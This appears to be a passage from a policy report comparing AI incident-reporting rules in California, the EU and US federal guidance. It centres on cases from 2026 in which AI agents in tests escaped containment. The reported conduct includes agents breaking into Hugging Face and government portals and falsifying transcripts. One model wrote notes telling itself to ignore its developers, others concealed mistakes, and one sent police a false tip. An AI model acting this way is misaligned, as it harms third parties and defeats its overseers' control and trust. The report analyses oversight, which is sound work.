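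The guide discloses that one co-author has since joined Cal OES, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has moved to OpenAI. These moves give its practical advice some weight, but two of the people involved now work for companies that the law regulates.

SB 53 provides only weak checks on incident reports. It requires Cal OES to review companies' reports but gives the agency no express power to demand logs, question staff or test the model. If a company reported that its agent had escaped because of a faulty setting, Cal OES would have no better way to verify this than the public had in July.

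### Narrow and wide triggers

One argument for a narrow reporting trigger is that reporting creates work for companies. In 2025 an opponent of California's bill, quoted by Kiowa County Press, complained that its "vague disclosure and reporting mandates create a new layer of operational burdens". Filling in a four-part form takes little time, but the company first has to investigate the event and get legal advice on whether it must be reported, often while its engineers are still trying to stop it.

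A broad reporting trigger could also hide serious cases among minor ones. AI agents often try to get around restrictions during tests, and if a state required a report each time one succeeded, a single large test could produce hundreds. Cal OES would then need enough specialists to sort them. Detailed reports would also contain trade secrets and unrepaired security flaws, so the state's files would attract thieves, as a central disclosure hub would, and exempting the files from public records laws would not prevent a break-in.

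Arnold and Llerena answer that the current trigger defeats the purpose of reporting. The state would learn of an incident that killed 50 people even if no company had to report it. It lacks early information, yet under the deception category a company must report an event only if it already demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Establishing that may require the investigation that a report should prompt.

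Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report whatever is likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and failures of safety measures. Companies would have to report model theft and loss of control even if no harm resulted. To limit the burden, a company could send a brief notice, then a fuller report once it had dealt with the incident, and could include less urgent events in periodic reports. They also warn against tying the duty to a company's own risk assessments without setting minimum standards for them, because a company could then avoid reporting by looking less carefully for risks.

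Their argument is stronger than the case for the current threshold, mainly because the existing duty is so light. The concern about noise is a good reason to group related events into one report and set a minimum level of seriousness, but not to wait for an injury.

In December, Bauer-Kahan introduced California's Assembly Bill 1, which would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). That change alone would have made the deception category easier to satisfy, but it would not have put the Hugging Face breach in the catastrophe category, because nobody was hurt. The bill would therefore also require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents like the breach, and let a state agency shut down models in an emergency. The legislature can take it up in January 2027.

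Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, supports amending it. He told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach if Newsom had not vetoed it in 2024. That is his opinion of a bill that never took effect, but SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits, so an independent auditor might have been examining OpenAI's safety practices before the agents escaped.

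With a wider reporting trigger, the state would hear about an incident sooner, but it would not necessarily get an explanation. Arnold and Llerena list what outsiders still needed to know in July, including how hard it was to escape the test environment, what instructions the agents had and whether OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before. A date and a short description would not have answered these questions, so they also want agencies to have the power to investigate.

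## Serious-incident reporting under the EU AI Act

California officials decided that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face breach to the state, but the company reported it to the European Union. The EU's AI Act covers more kinds of harm than the US state laws, and the officials who enforce it can demand evidence. As in the United States, though, the company first decides whether an incident is serious enough to report.

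### One duty for products and one for models

Article 73 of the Act applies to "high-risk" AI systems, which are products for sensitive uses such as hiring, marking exams or dispatching emergency services. The company that makes the product must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority (a product-safety regulator) in the country where the incident happened. That authority must then notify the European Commission, the EU's executive.

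Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Latham & Watkins advises companies with both duties to align their reporting processes where possible.

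In July 2026, the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the reporting rules for companies that make both a high-risk product and the model it is built on. They report incidents with the product to the AI Office, which forwards the information to one national authority. Exceptions include medical devices, critical infrastructure and some systems that police forces and banks provide. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the change as part of a broader move towards central enforcement.

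### What makes an incident serious

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of four results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

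The word "indirectly" widens the definition considerably. Standard Intelligence, a compliance guide, gives the example of an AI system that contributes to an error when a doctor makes the final decision. The fundamental rights category can also cover harm without injury. A hiring program that illegally rejects women could qualify, although most companies' bug-bounty rules would exclude a report about it.

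Near misses, such as the prescription that a pharmacist corrected in time, do not qualify. The European Commission (2025) notes in draft guidance on Article 73 that the Act defines "serious incident" but not "incident", and that companies do not have to report mere incidents. According to Hunton, the draft's examples of an incident or malfunction include misclassifications, sharp drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour. Companies must report these only if they lead to one of the four results.

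Reporting deadlines depend on what the incident caused. For general-purpose models, the deadlines come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that the European Commission published in July 2025.

| Result | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Models with systemic risk (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
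| Widespread breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 2 days | 15 days, as for any such breach |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights | No separate category | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or another breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

These deadlines are outer limits. Under Article 73, a company must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It may send an incomplete report first. Under the Code, the reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. After its initial report, the company must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The later reports must include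 the company's own root-cause analysis, covering the inputs, the outputs and any safeguards that failed.

### The legal weight of the Code and the guidance

Neither the Code nor the guidance is law. Signing the Code is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. Under the July regulation, such codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption that a signatory complies with the Act. But signatories can use a code to demonstrate compliance if the Commission has assessed it as adequate, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* reports that the Commission and the member states' AI Board accept this one. A company that has not signed must show in some other way that it meets Article 55.

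The Commission's guidance sets out how the Commission interprets the Act, so a company that ignores the guidance takes a risk, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The draft guidance also does not cover Article 55. Latham & Watkins suggest that model developers can use the draft as a reference point, but this gives them little certainty about an incident such as the Hugging Face breach.

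### Which duties apply now

The reporting duty on models has applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Article 73, which covers high-risk systems, took effect on 2 August 2026, but the July regulation postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

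Until then, Article 73 probably has little practical effect, because a company can argue that its product is not yet legally high-risk. Even after those dates, the duty may not apply to many older products, because the Act will generally cover systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly. For AI in machinery, the Commission must write separate safety rules that reflect Article 73 and apply by August 2028.

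### One failure, three companies' worth of evidence

Suppose that in March 2028 a Belgian fire brigade uses a program that ranks emergency calls by urgency. A software firm built the program on a US developer's general-purpose model and launched it two months earlier. A woman calls about a smell of burning, the program puts her call near the bottom of the queue, and she dies in the fire.

| Party | Whom it must tell | What it can know |
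|---|---|---|
| Fire brigade | The software firm immediately, then the Belgian authority | The recording of the call, what the dispatcher did and when the engine left |
| Software firm | The Belgian authority, within 10 days | Its instructions to the model, the text it sent and the ranking it received |
| Model developer | The AI Office, within 10 days of learning that its model was involved | How it trained the model, whether it has changed the model since, and any similar complaints |

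Each party has evidence the others lack. The brigade can show that the call came in and that help arrived late. The software firm can replay the call and may find that the model ranks "a smell of burning" below "smoke", but it cannot tell whether the model's training or the firm's own instructions caused this. The developer could investigate the training but may not know that anyone has died.

Article 73 does not require the software firm to tell the developer. If nobody does, the developer's 10-day period never starts, and the AI Office may hear of the death only through the national authority. The Code asks developers to tell companies that build on their models how to report incidents. The AI Office has also opened a reporting channel for these companies, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Both measures will help only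 if the software firm suspects the model was involved.

Article 73 requires the software firm to inform the authorities before altering its system in a way that could affect a later inquiry. But the developer could unknowingly destroy evidence by replacing the underlying model in a routine update.

If the US developer had made the ranking program itself, it would report to the AI Office, which would pass the information to the country where the developer or its legal representative is based, possibly Ireland. The Belgian authority would still hear from the fire brigade, but the July regulation does not require the Office to send that authority the developer's report. If the program had also leaked callers' personal data, EU data protection law would require a separate report, as Agent Liability EU points out.

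### The Hugging Face breach under the EU definition

The breach does not fit neatly into any of the four categories:

| Result | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Death or serious harm to health | None | The breach injured nobody |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | Many companies depend on models and datasets that Hugging Face hosts | Hugging Face may not count as critical infrastructure, and it recovered |
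| Breach of fundamental-rights obligations | Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so a leak of Europeans' personal data could qualify | The known losses were credentials and private code |
| Serious harm to property | Agents ran code on Hugging Face's machines and copied four private repositories | The known financial harm was limited |

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The first claim is easiest to defend as harm to property, because the Act sets no minimum sum, unlike California's $1 billion for a catastrophe, and a company that has to rebuild compromised systems has suffered a real loss. The second claim follows from the same definition. If agents broke into a company, looked around and left without damaging or taking anything, the event might not produce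 any of the four results, even though it would reveal just as much about the model.

*OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) raises the contrary view that the Act may not have required OpenAI's report. On a strict reading, copying code does not destroy it, and the cost of investigating a break-in is not "serious harm to property". The word "serious" must also exclude some losses.

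The Code makes the case for reporting the Hugging Face breach stronger than the case against it. It sets a separate five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches and expressly includes cyberattacks, a term that fits this breach well. A voluntary code cannot add a fifth category to the Act's definition, so this does not prove that the law required a report. But OpenAI had signed the Code, and failing to report would have put at risk its simplest way of showing compliance with Article 55. OpenAI learned of its models' role on 20 July at the latest, so its deadline would have been no later than 25 July.

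### The exemption for research

The breach also happened during a test, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers argue this exemption puts such incidents beyond the Act's reach. Most of the agents in the attack ran on an internal model that OpenAI says it never meant to release.

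There are several answers to this argument. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face is a real company, although OpenAI had not planned to test anything there. The exemption is also harder to claim for the remaining agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may apply even to models that companies never release publicly. act legal notes that the Code's reporting commitments cover a model's whole life cycle, so signatories have accepted that these commitments apply before release.

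*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans suggested to Bloomberg that the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This would let the Commission act against OpenAI without proving that the breach was a serious incident, but it would not settle what the next company has to report.

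In September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, partly by guessing credentials it treated as within the test's scope. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts were questioning how far the EU's powers extend as such escapes accumulated. Of the two obstacles, the exemption matters more for future incidents, because companies run many of their riskiest tests on unreleased models.

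### The RubyGems incident

OpenAI did not file a report on every incident. In September, independent security researchers revealed that in May its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. They alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that it could not confirm the allegation, and that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information.

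A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had sent no formal report. The spokesperson did not confirm a breach of the EU's rules, although the headline of Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* suggests one. If OpenAI's account is right, the agents caused none of the four results, and the company did not have to file a report. Even if the researchers are right, an attempted attack that caused no damage might still fall outside the definition.

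OpenAI also filed no report about a German-language website that its agents had used as a makeshift message board. Euractiv infers that the company may be reading "serious incident" narrowly, since the Hugging Face breach appears to be the worst of its known incidents. This inference is plausible, though it rests on only three cases. Earlier that month, the Commission had urged AI developers to take incident reporting seriously.

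Each company currently has to decide for itself which incidents are serious enough to report. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, written before the Act took effect, raises the question of how companies could judge seriousness uniformly when that judgement also decides whether the reporting process starts. In the RubyGems case, for example, OpenAI was best placed to judge whether the agents had attempted an attack because it had their transcripts, but it also had the most to lose from concluding that they had.

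### Requests for information, but no formal proceedings

News reports differ on what the Commission did next. Some say it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic by October, and others say it had only asked questions.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models |
| 12 October | The press reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients |
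| 14 October | Euronews reports that the EU is investigating both companies |
| November | The Commission is reported to have asked both for further details of their incidents |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings could open in December or January |

The August date comes from Mätzler, who represents model developers in the EU. He says the document is titled "Simple request for information" and that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published the same week, called the requests the first use of the Commission's new powers. Virkkunen did not name the recipients at that point. More than 30 companies received requests, some about copyright, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

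Stanciuc says the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic were sent in October. October may be when a second round went out, or when Virkkunen named the two companies. Constantin, citing Euronews, adds that both had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had judged insufficient.

The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by early December. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls this an "investigation", which is fair in the everyday sense of the word.

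The Commission's questions go well beyond what a company would put in an incident report. Virkkunen said that the first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what each company had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. If OpenAI and Anthropic answered fully, the AI Office now has a list of incidents that includes some the companies had not considered serious enough to report.

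### What the AI Office can demand

Unlike California's emergency office, the AI Office can test what a company tells it. For general-purpose models, the Act provides a series of steps:

1. **Documents and information.** The Commission can require a developer to supply its technical documentation and anything else needed to judge compliance. After an incident, this could include transcripts and training records.
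2. **Evaluation.** If the documents are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, the Commission can test the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can request access through an interface or by further technical means, including source code.
3. **Corrective measures.** The Commission can ask the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. **Fines.** A developer that breaks the rules, refuses a request or gives misleading answers can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

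For a company with revenue of €20 billion, a 3 percent fine is €600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Because the EU fine can be so large, a company that hides an incident now risks losing far more than it would probably lose by disclosing it.

The Commission could use these powers to answer some of the questions that METR's inquiry left open. It could ask to search OpenAI's training data and run the internal model, neither of which METR could do, and OpenAI would have to justify a refusal to an authority that can fine it. The research exemption might give OpenAI grounds to refuse, and the Commission would need staff who could interpret what it received.

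The July regulation gives the AI Office stronger powers over products that a company builds on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The Office can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and order a company to preserve data. It can also impose daily penalties on a company that obstructs it. But it can inspect only premises in the EU, and much of the evidence about a US company's model is likely to be in the United States.

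The same regulation uses "simple request" for a question that a company may decline to answer, though any answer it gives must be accurate. That provision concerns AI products, but the August requests went to model developers, who must reply under a separate article. Inside IT also describes the requests as binding. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore probably could not ignore them, despite their mild title.

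The Office can also learn of incidents from people outside the company's management. Mätzler reports that the Office has launched tools for complaints and for whistleblowers. An employee who had seen the RubyGems transcripts could have used a whistleblower tool to report the incident without waiting for OpenAI to decide whether it was serious.

### What the Act leaves to discretion

The Commission may appoint independent experts, but it does not have to do so after an incident. OpenAI notified the authorities about Hugging Face, but GovAI points out that the EU's reporting rules do not require an independent external investigation. A developer that has signed the Code must analyse the root cause itself, and the AI Office may accept that analysis without checking it.

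In November three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers wrote an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk describes. They argued that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including figures on computing power and test results, and to follow its information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. Their criticism fairly describes the first four months, when the Office had publicly used only its mildest powers, but that is a short time for a new regulator to build a case that will survive in court.

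Other developers also have no right to see what the Office learns. Incident reports are confidential, and the Office may use information it collects about AI products under its new powers only to enforce the Act. It must publish its decisions when it finds that a product breaks the rules or when it accepts a company's binding commitments, but those decisions come at the end of formal proceedings. If the Commission is satisfied with OpenAI's answers and goes no further, Google's engineers will have no EU account of how the agents escaped and will have to rely on what OpenAI and METR have published.

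## Voluntary company disclosures and the US federal channel

OpenAI and METR chose to publish what they knew about the Hugging Face breach. Most other disclosures of runaway AI agents in 2026 were also voluntary, at least in the United States. Fischer and Presta found at the end of November that no US federal law clearly required companies to report such events. Companies disclosed several anyway, but often months late.

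### Four disclosures

In June, OpenAI asked an experimental model to find how much the Australian government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The model was supposed to use published statistics, but when it had trouble finding the figure, it accessed non-public parts of a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of OpenAI's statement, which says the company has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records. OpenAI's review also found activity on three other Australian government sites. On one of them, the national health statistics institute's site, agents tried and failed to get past access controls.

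Google's case began in May with a security test run by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models. Irregular had invented a company for Gemini to attack, but the name overlapped with a real internet domain, and some test environments had internet access by mistake. Gemini entered the systems of three real companies. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google said that the model stopped when it determined that the companies were real, and that the behaviour was not misalignment.

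Anthropic disclosed two cases in which a model submitted a form to a public authority. In the first, a model was meant to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that. It did this once in May and 19 times in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026), and nobody had processed the applications when the episode came to light.

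In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it told Philadelphia police that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions banned logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but "did not rule out form submissions". The tip was flagged as spam and never reached an investigator.

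| | Event | Detection | Notice to the affected party | First publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, by Australia's prime minister |
| Google and three companies | May | Probably by late July | By 18 September | 18 September, after a newspaper asked |
| Anthropic's visa applications | May and August | By October | Unclear | October, by Anthropic |
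| Anthropic's false police tip | 18 July | Late September | Early October | 9 October, by Anthropic |

The Medicare dates are in Australian time. Most come from the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the breach to 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026), probably because it was still 18 June in the United States. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that Albanese made the breach public during the UN General Assembly in New York. OpenAI published a statement and apology several days later.

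The late July date for Google is an inference. Fischer and Presta report that the company waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) gives the date of the police tip, and Hoefer gives the dates of its detection and of the notice to the police.

### Three delays

**Time to detection.** OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach, and Anthropic took about ten weeks to find the police tip. OpenAI might have taken much longer if the Hugging Face breach had not prompted it to review "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

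Better monitoring can shorten this delay, but a reporting deadline cannot, because the deadline starts only when the company knows that something has happened. If someone had noticed the visa application in May, for example, Anthropic could have corrected the test before August. Anthropic has now turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". OpenAI has added network restrictions and expanded its monitoring.

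**From detection to notice.** OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August but did not write to Services Australia for another 29 days. A deadline would have helped here. With the 72-hour limit that New York and Illinois have chosen for their state reports, OpenAI would have had to write by 15 August, 26 days earlier. With California's 15 days, it would have had until 27 August. But Services Australia would still have heard 57 or 69 days after the breach, instead of 83. For the police tip, a deadline would have saved perhaps a week out of about eleven. (The police, whose criticism The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports, spoke of a two-month delay.)

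A law that sets a reporting deadline also has to name the right recipient. The state laws require companies to report to state offices, so an affected company or agency might not hear about an incident if the office doesn't share the report.

OpenAI has since admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of finishing its investigation first. Even after the delay, its notice was incomplete. The email to Services Australia said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the public statement less than three weeks later lists credentials among the data the model retrieved. OpenAI may have discovered this in between. A short early notice followed by corrections, as the EU allows, would have served the agency better.

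The public learned of the Medicare breach 14 days after OpenAI's email. Some delay before publication is useful because it gives the affected party time to repair the flaw. The tabled messages show government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. A publication deadline could shorten the delay, but a very short one could expose a system that is still vulnerable.

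Part of this delay occurred inside the Australian government. OpenAI had sent its email to an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff found it almost 36 hours later during a daily check. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. An agreed contact for urgent reports might have shortened the government's part of the delay, but a deadline for OpenAI or better monitoring of its models would not have.

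### OpenAI's six incidents and its time targets

On 16 September, a week after emailing Services Australia, OpenAI published accounts of six other incidents, which Fried and Sabin (2026) describe in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. An unreleased model had written notes for its own later use that included directions to ignore its developers' messages, and OpenAI found 27 such notes. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to conceal mistakes and invent missing historical data. In another case, agents told to use only local files put a workbook on public hosting services so that other agents could fetch it.

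This disclosure was also slow, since the earliest incident dated from the previous October. But it covered events that outsiders would probably never have discovered. Nobody was injured, so the state laws would almost certainly not have required a report, and a journalist would have had no victim to interview.

OpenAI also announced a procedure for future cases. Any employee can flag a case, and the company's safety and alignment teams then decide how much investigation it needs. OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations will take longer, and OpenAI expects most of these to be complex cases that involve third parties.

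The short targets therefore apply mainly to incidents that affected nobody outside the company. The Medicare breach would almost certainly have gone on the slow track, even though Services Australia needed prompt news more than any reader of the six accounts did. OpenAI may issue an initial notice while it is still investigating, but legal, security and disclosure obligations can delay the details. The targets are also promises that OpenAI can change. Outsiders will struggle to check whether the company met them, because they cannot see when an employee first flagged a case.

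Employees who think OpenAI should disclose an incident can appeal to senior leadership if the reviewers overrule them. Sharing information outside the company is riskier. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of them had been the company's contact for METR and Redwood Research during the Hugging Face inquiry. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Whether or not the firings were justified, they may make other employees more cautious about talking to investigators.

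### Two accounts of the same incident

In October, Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI models, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, for answers that did not exist, and tried to break into the site. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy, but they realised it was a copy and twice returned to the real site. Neely (2026) recounts in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* that both organisations published reports on the same day in November, although no regulator had asked for either.

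In its report, Trajectory described its own failures, including a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave. Epoch could not have known about this gap from its side. In its own report, Epoch proposed that companies testing AI should, at minimum, get informed consent beforehand, monitor actively during the test, and report fully afterwards.

Readers can compare the tester's account of what its agents did with the website owner's account of what it saw. They can also compare accounts of the Medicare breach, but only because a senator asked for the government's messages. They can't make such a comparison for Google's case, in which the three companies remain unnamed.

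Neely thinks each organisation was candid because it knew the other would publish. That is plausible, but the pressure to be candid will be weaker in many cases, because it depends on the affected party learning of the incident, keeping its own records and being willing to speak. A small firm whose website an agent had entered might do none of these things, and one that depends on the AI company for business may prefer to stay quiet. Neely acknowledges that two reports are weak evidence and that both organisations had reputations to protect.

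### The federal definition of a control incident

On 16 October, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance for companies that train or test highly capable agents. The guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), uses the Trump administration's term for advanced AI, "super intelligence".

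The guidance defines a control incident as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These limits may be explicit or implicit, but they must be meant to define the task or ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. A control incident can happen during development, testing or ordinary use, and need not affect anyone outside the company.

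A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. This differs from the usual meaning of "near miss", which concerns harm. Under the guidance, an agent causes a near miss if it almost escapes its test environment and a full control incident if it does escape, even if it harms nobody. The failed attempts at the Australian health statistics institute are harder to classify, because trying to get past another organisation's controls may itself be a significant uninstructed action.

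In a cybersecurity incident, an information system is the target. In a control incident, the AI system is the source. One event can be both, but an agent that makes an unauthorised payment or moves a machine without permission can cause a control incident without attacking any computer. The definitions would probably apply to these cases as follows:

| Case | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
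|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model enters the Medicare portal | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini enters three companies' systems | Arguable, since it took them for authorised targets | Yes |
| Anthropic's model files real visa applications | Probably, since it left the practice form | Probably not |
| Anthropic's model sends police a false tip | Arguable, since its instructions did not rule out forms | Probably not |
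| A stranger's hidden text makes a shop's agent leak customer data | No, since an attacker directed it | Yes |

Unlike the state laws, the guidance does not require injury or large-scale damage, so it would clearly cover the Hugging Face breach. Its weak point is the word "significant", because the guidance leaves severity scores to future work and companies have to decide for themselves how serious an uninstructed action must be. The agencies' descriptions also differ. The NSA (2026) press release describes control incidents as actions with "real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A company that read only the press release might leave out an agent that took over an internal server, which the guidance would include.

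### The evidence that companies should keep

The guidance sets out ten practices, from limiting what an agent can reach to informing the public. According to Hoefer, after an incident developers should preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, analyze the root cause and write an after-action report. They should also keep logs that are hard to tamper with. Such logs would have helped at OpenAI, where agents falsified parts of their transcripts and gained administrator access to internal systems.

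Another practice is for companies to verify and strengthen containment before they let agents resume work. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests two days after it found that agents had taken control of an internal service. A careful check during those two days might have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face.

The guidance also recommends that developers set up channels for affected third parties to report incidents, and that they work with independent auditors and evaluators. If developers followed all of the guidance, an investigator would find much better records than METR did. But the guidance is voluntary, so it gives investigators no right to see those records.

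### The White House's demand for disclosure

The White House had already started to ask for more. In late September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of controls and audits. Duball describes it as nonbinding and reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, circulated a preliminary version before the companies met President Trump. Zuckerberg called it "a start". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said the companies would have to make their commitments more specific. Until they do, it will be hard to tell whether a company has broken them.

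In October, President Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. After Anthropic's disclosures, the task force demanded that AI companies report incidents with their models "immediately" and repair any damage promptly. At its first formal meeting a few days later, it assigned Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a federal reporting process. The guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA came out the next day.

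The demand to report "immediately" is stricter than any deadline in the state laws, but it has no clear legal force. It also leaves out practical details, such as whether companies should report when a monitor raises an alert or once staff have confirmed it. The task force's scope is wider than the guidance's because it includes breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, including attacks by outsiders, which the guidance does not treat as control incidents. A company might therefore report a jailbreak to the task force without recording a control incident.

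In early November, Hoefer described the federal system as still being built. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, lists areas for future work, including evidence collection, information sharing, and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users. At the start of December, companies had voluntary guidance and a demand from the White House, but still no federal law clearly required them to report incidents.

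### Candour and selection

Voluntary disclosure has produced far more detail than the state laws require. Anthropic explained which instruction it had failed to give, and OpenAI described the task that led its model into the Medicare portal. Disclosure can also be quick once a company has found an incident. Anthropic published its account of the police tip within about two weeks of detecting the tip, before any federal reporting process existed. A strict legal duty could make such accounts shorter, because lawyers would review each sentence for admissions.

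But companies choose what to publish. Of the four cases in the first table, only Anthropic's two became public on the company's own initiative. By 30 September, according to Duball, OpenAI had sent incident notices to 100 third parties. The notices covered cases in which its models had bypassed security controls, might have made an online service unavailable, or had otherwise harmed a website or service. The public has detailed accounts of only a few of these cases. Publishing the total was useful because it shows how much the individual accounts leave out, but readers cannot tell whether the published cases are typical or the least embarrassing.

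Selective disclosure also makes comparisons between companies unfair, because a company that searches its old logs and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that never searches. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, noted that Google had been one of the only AI labs not to disclose a security lapse. Readers could have taken that as a sign of a better safety record, although Gemini had entered the three companies' systems in May.

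No outside party is required to check the companies' accounts. Google decided that Gemini's behaviour was not misalignment, and the public has no transcripts to test that judgement against. Services Australia could compare OpenAI's claims with its own server records, but it could not see why the model acted as it did. Hoefer adds that a candid report can help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as a safety engineer, which gives companies a reason to leave out what they knew and when.

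Federal reporting could get incident reports to readers with technical expertise, but the public might learn nothing from them. The official designing the process works in the Department of War, and one of the agencies behind the guidance is an intelligence service. The guidance treats notifying the government and informing the public as separate practices, so a company could do only the first. Officials would have good reasons to withhold some details, particularly about unrepaired flaws. But most of the benefits Hoefer expects from incident reports depend on people outside government reading them. An insurer trying to learn which safeguards reduce risk, for example, would gain nothing from a report that stayed with the NSA.

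## What a more unified reporting system would need

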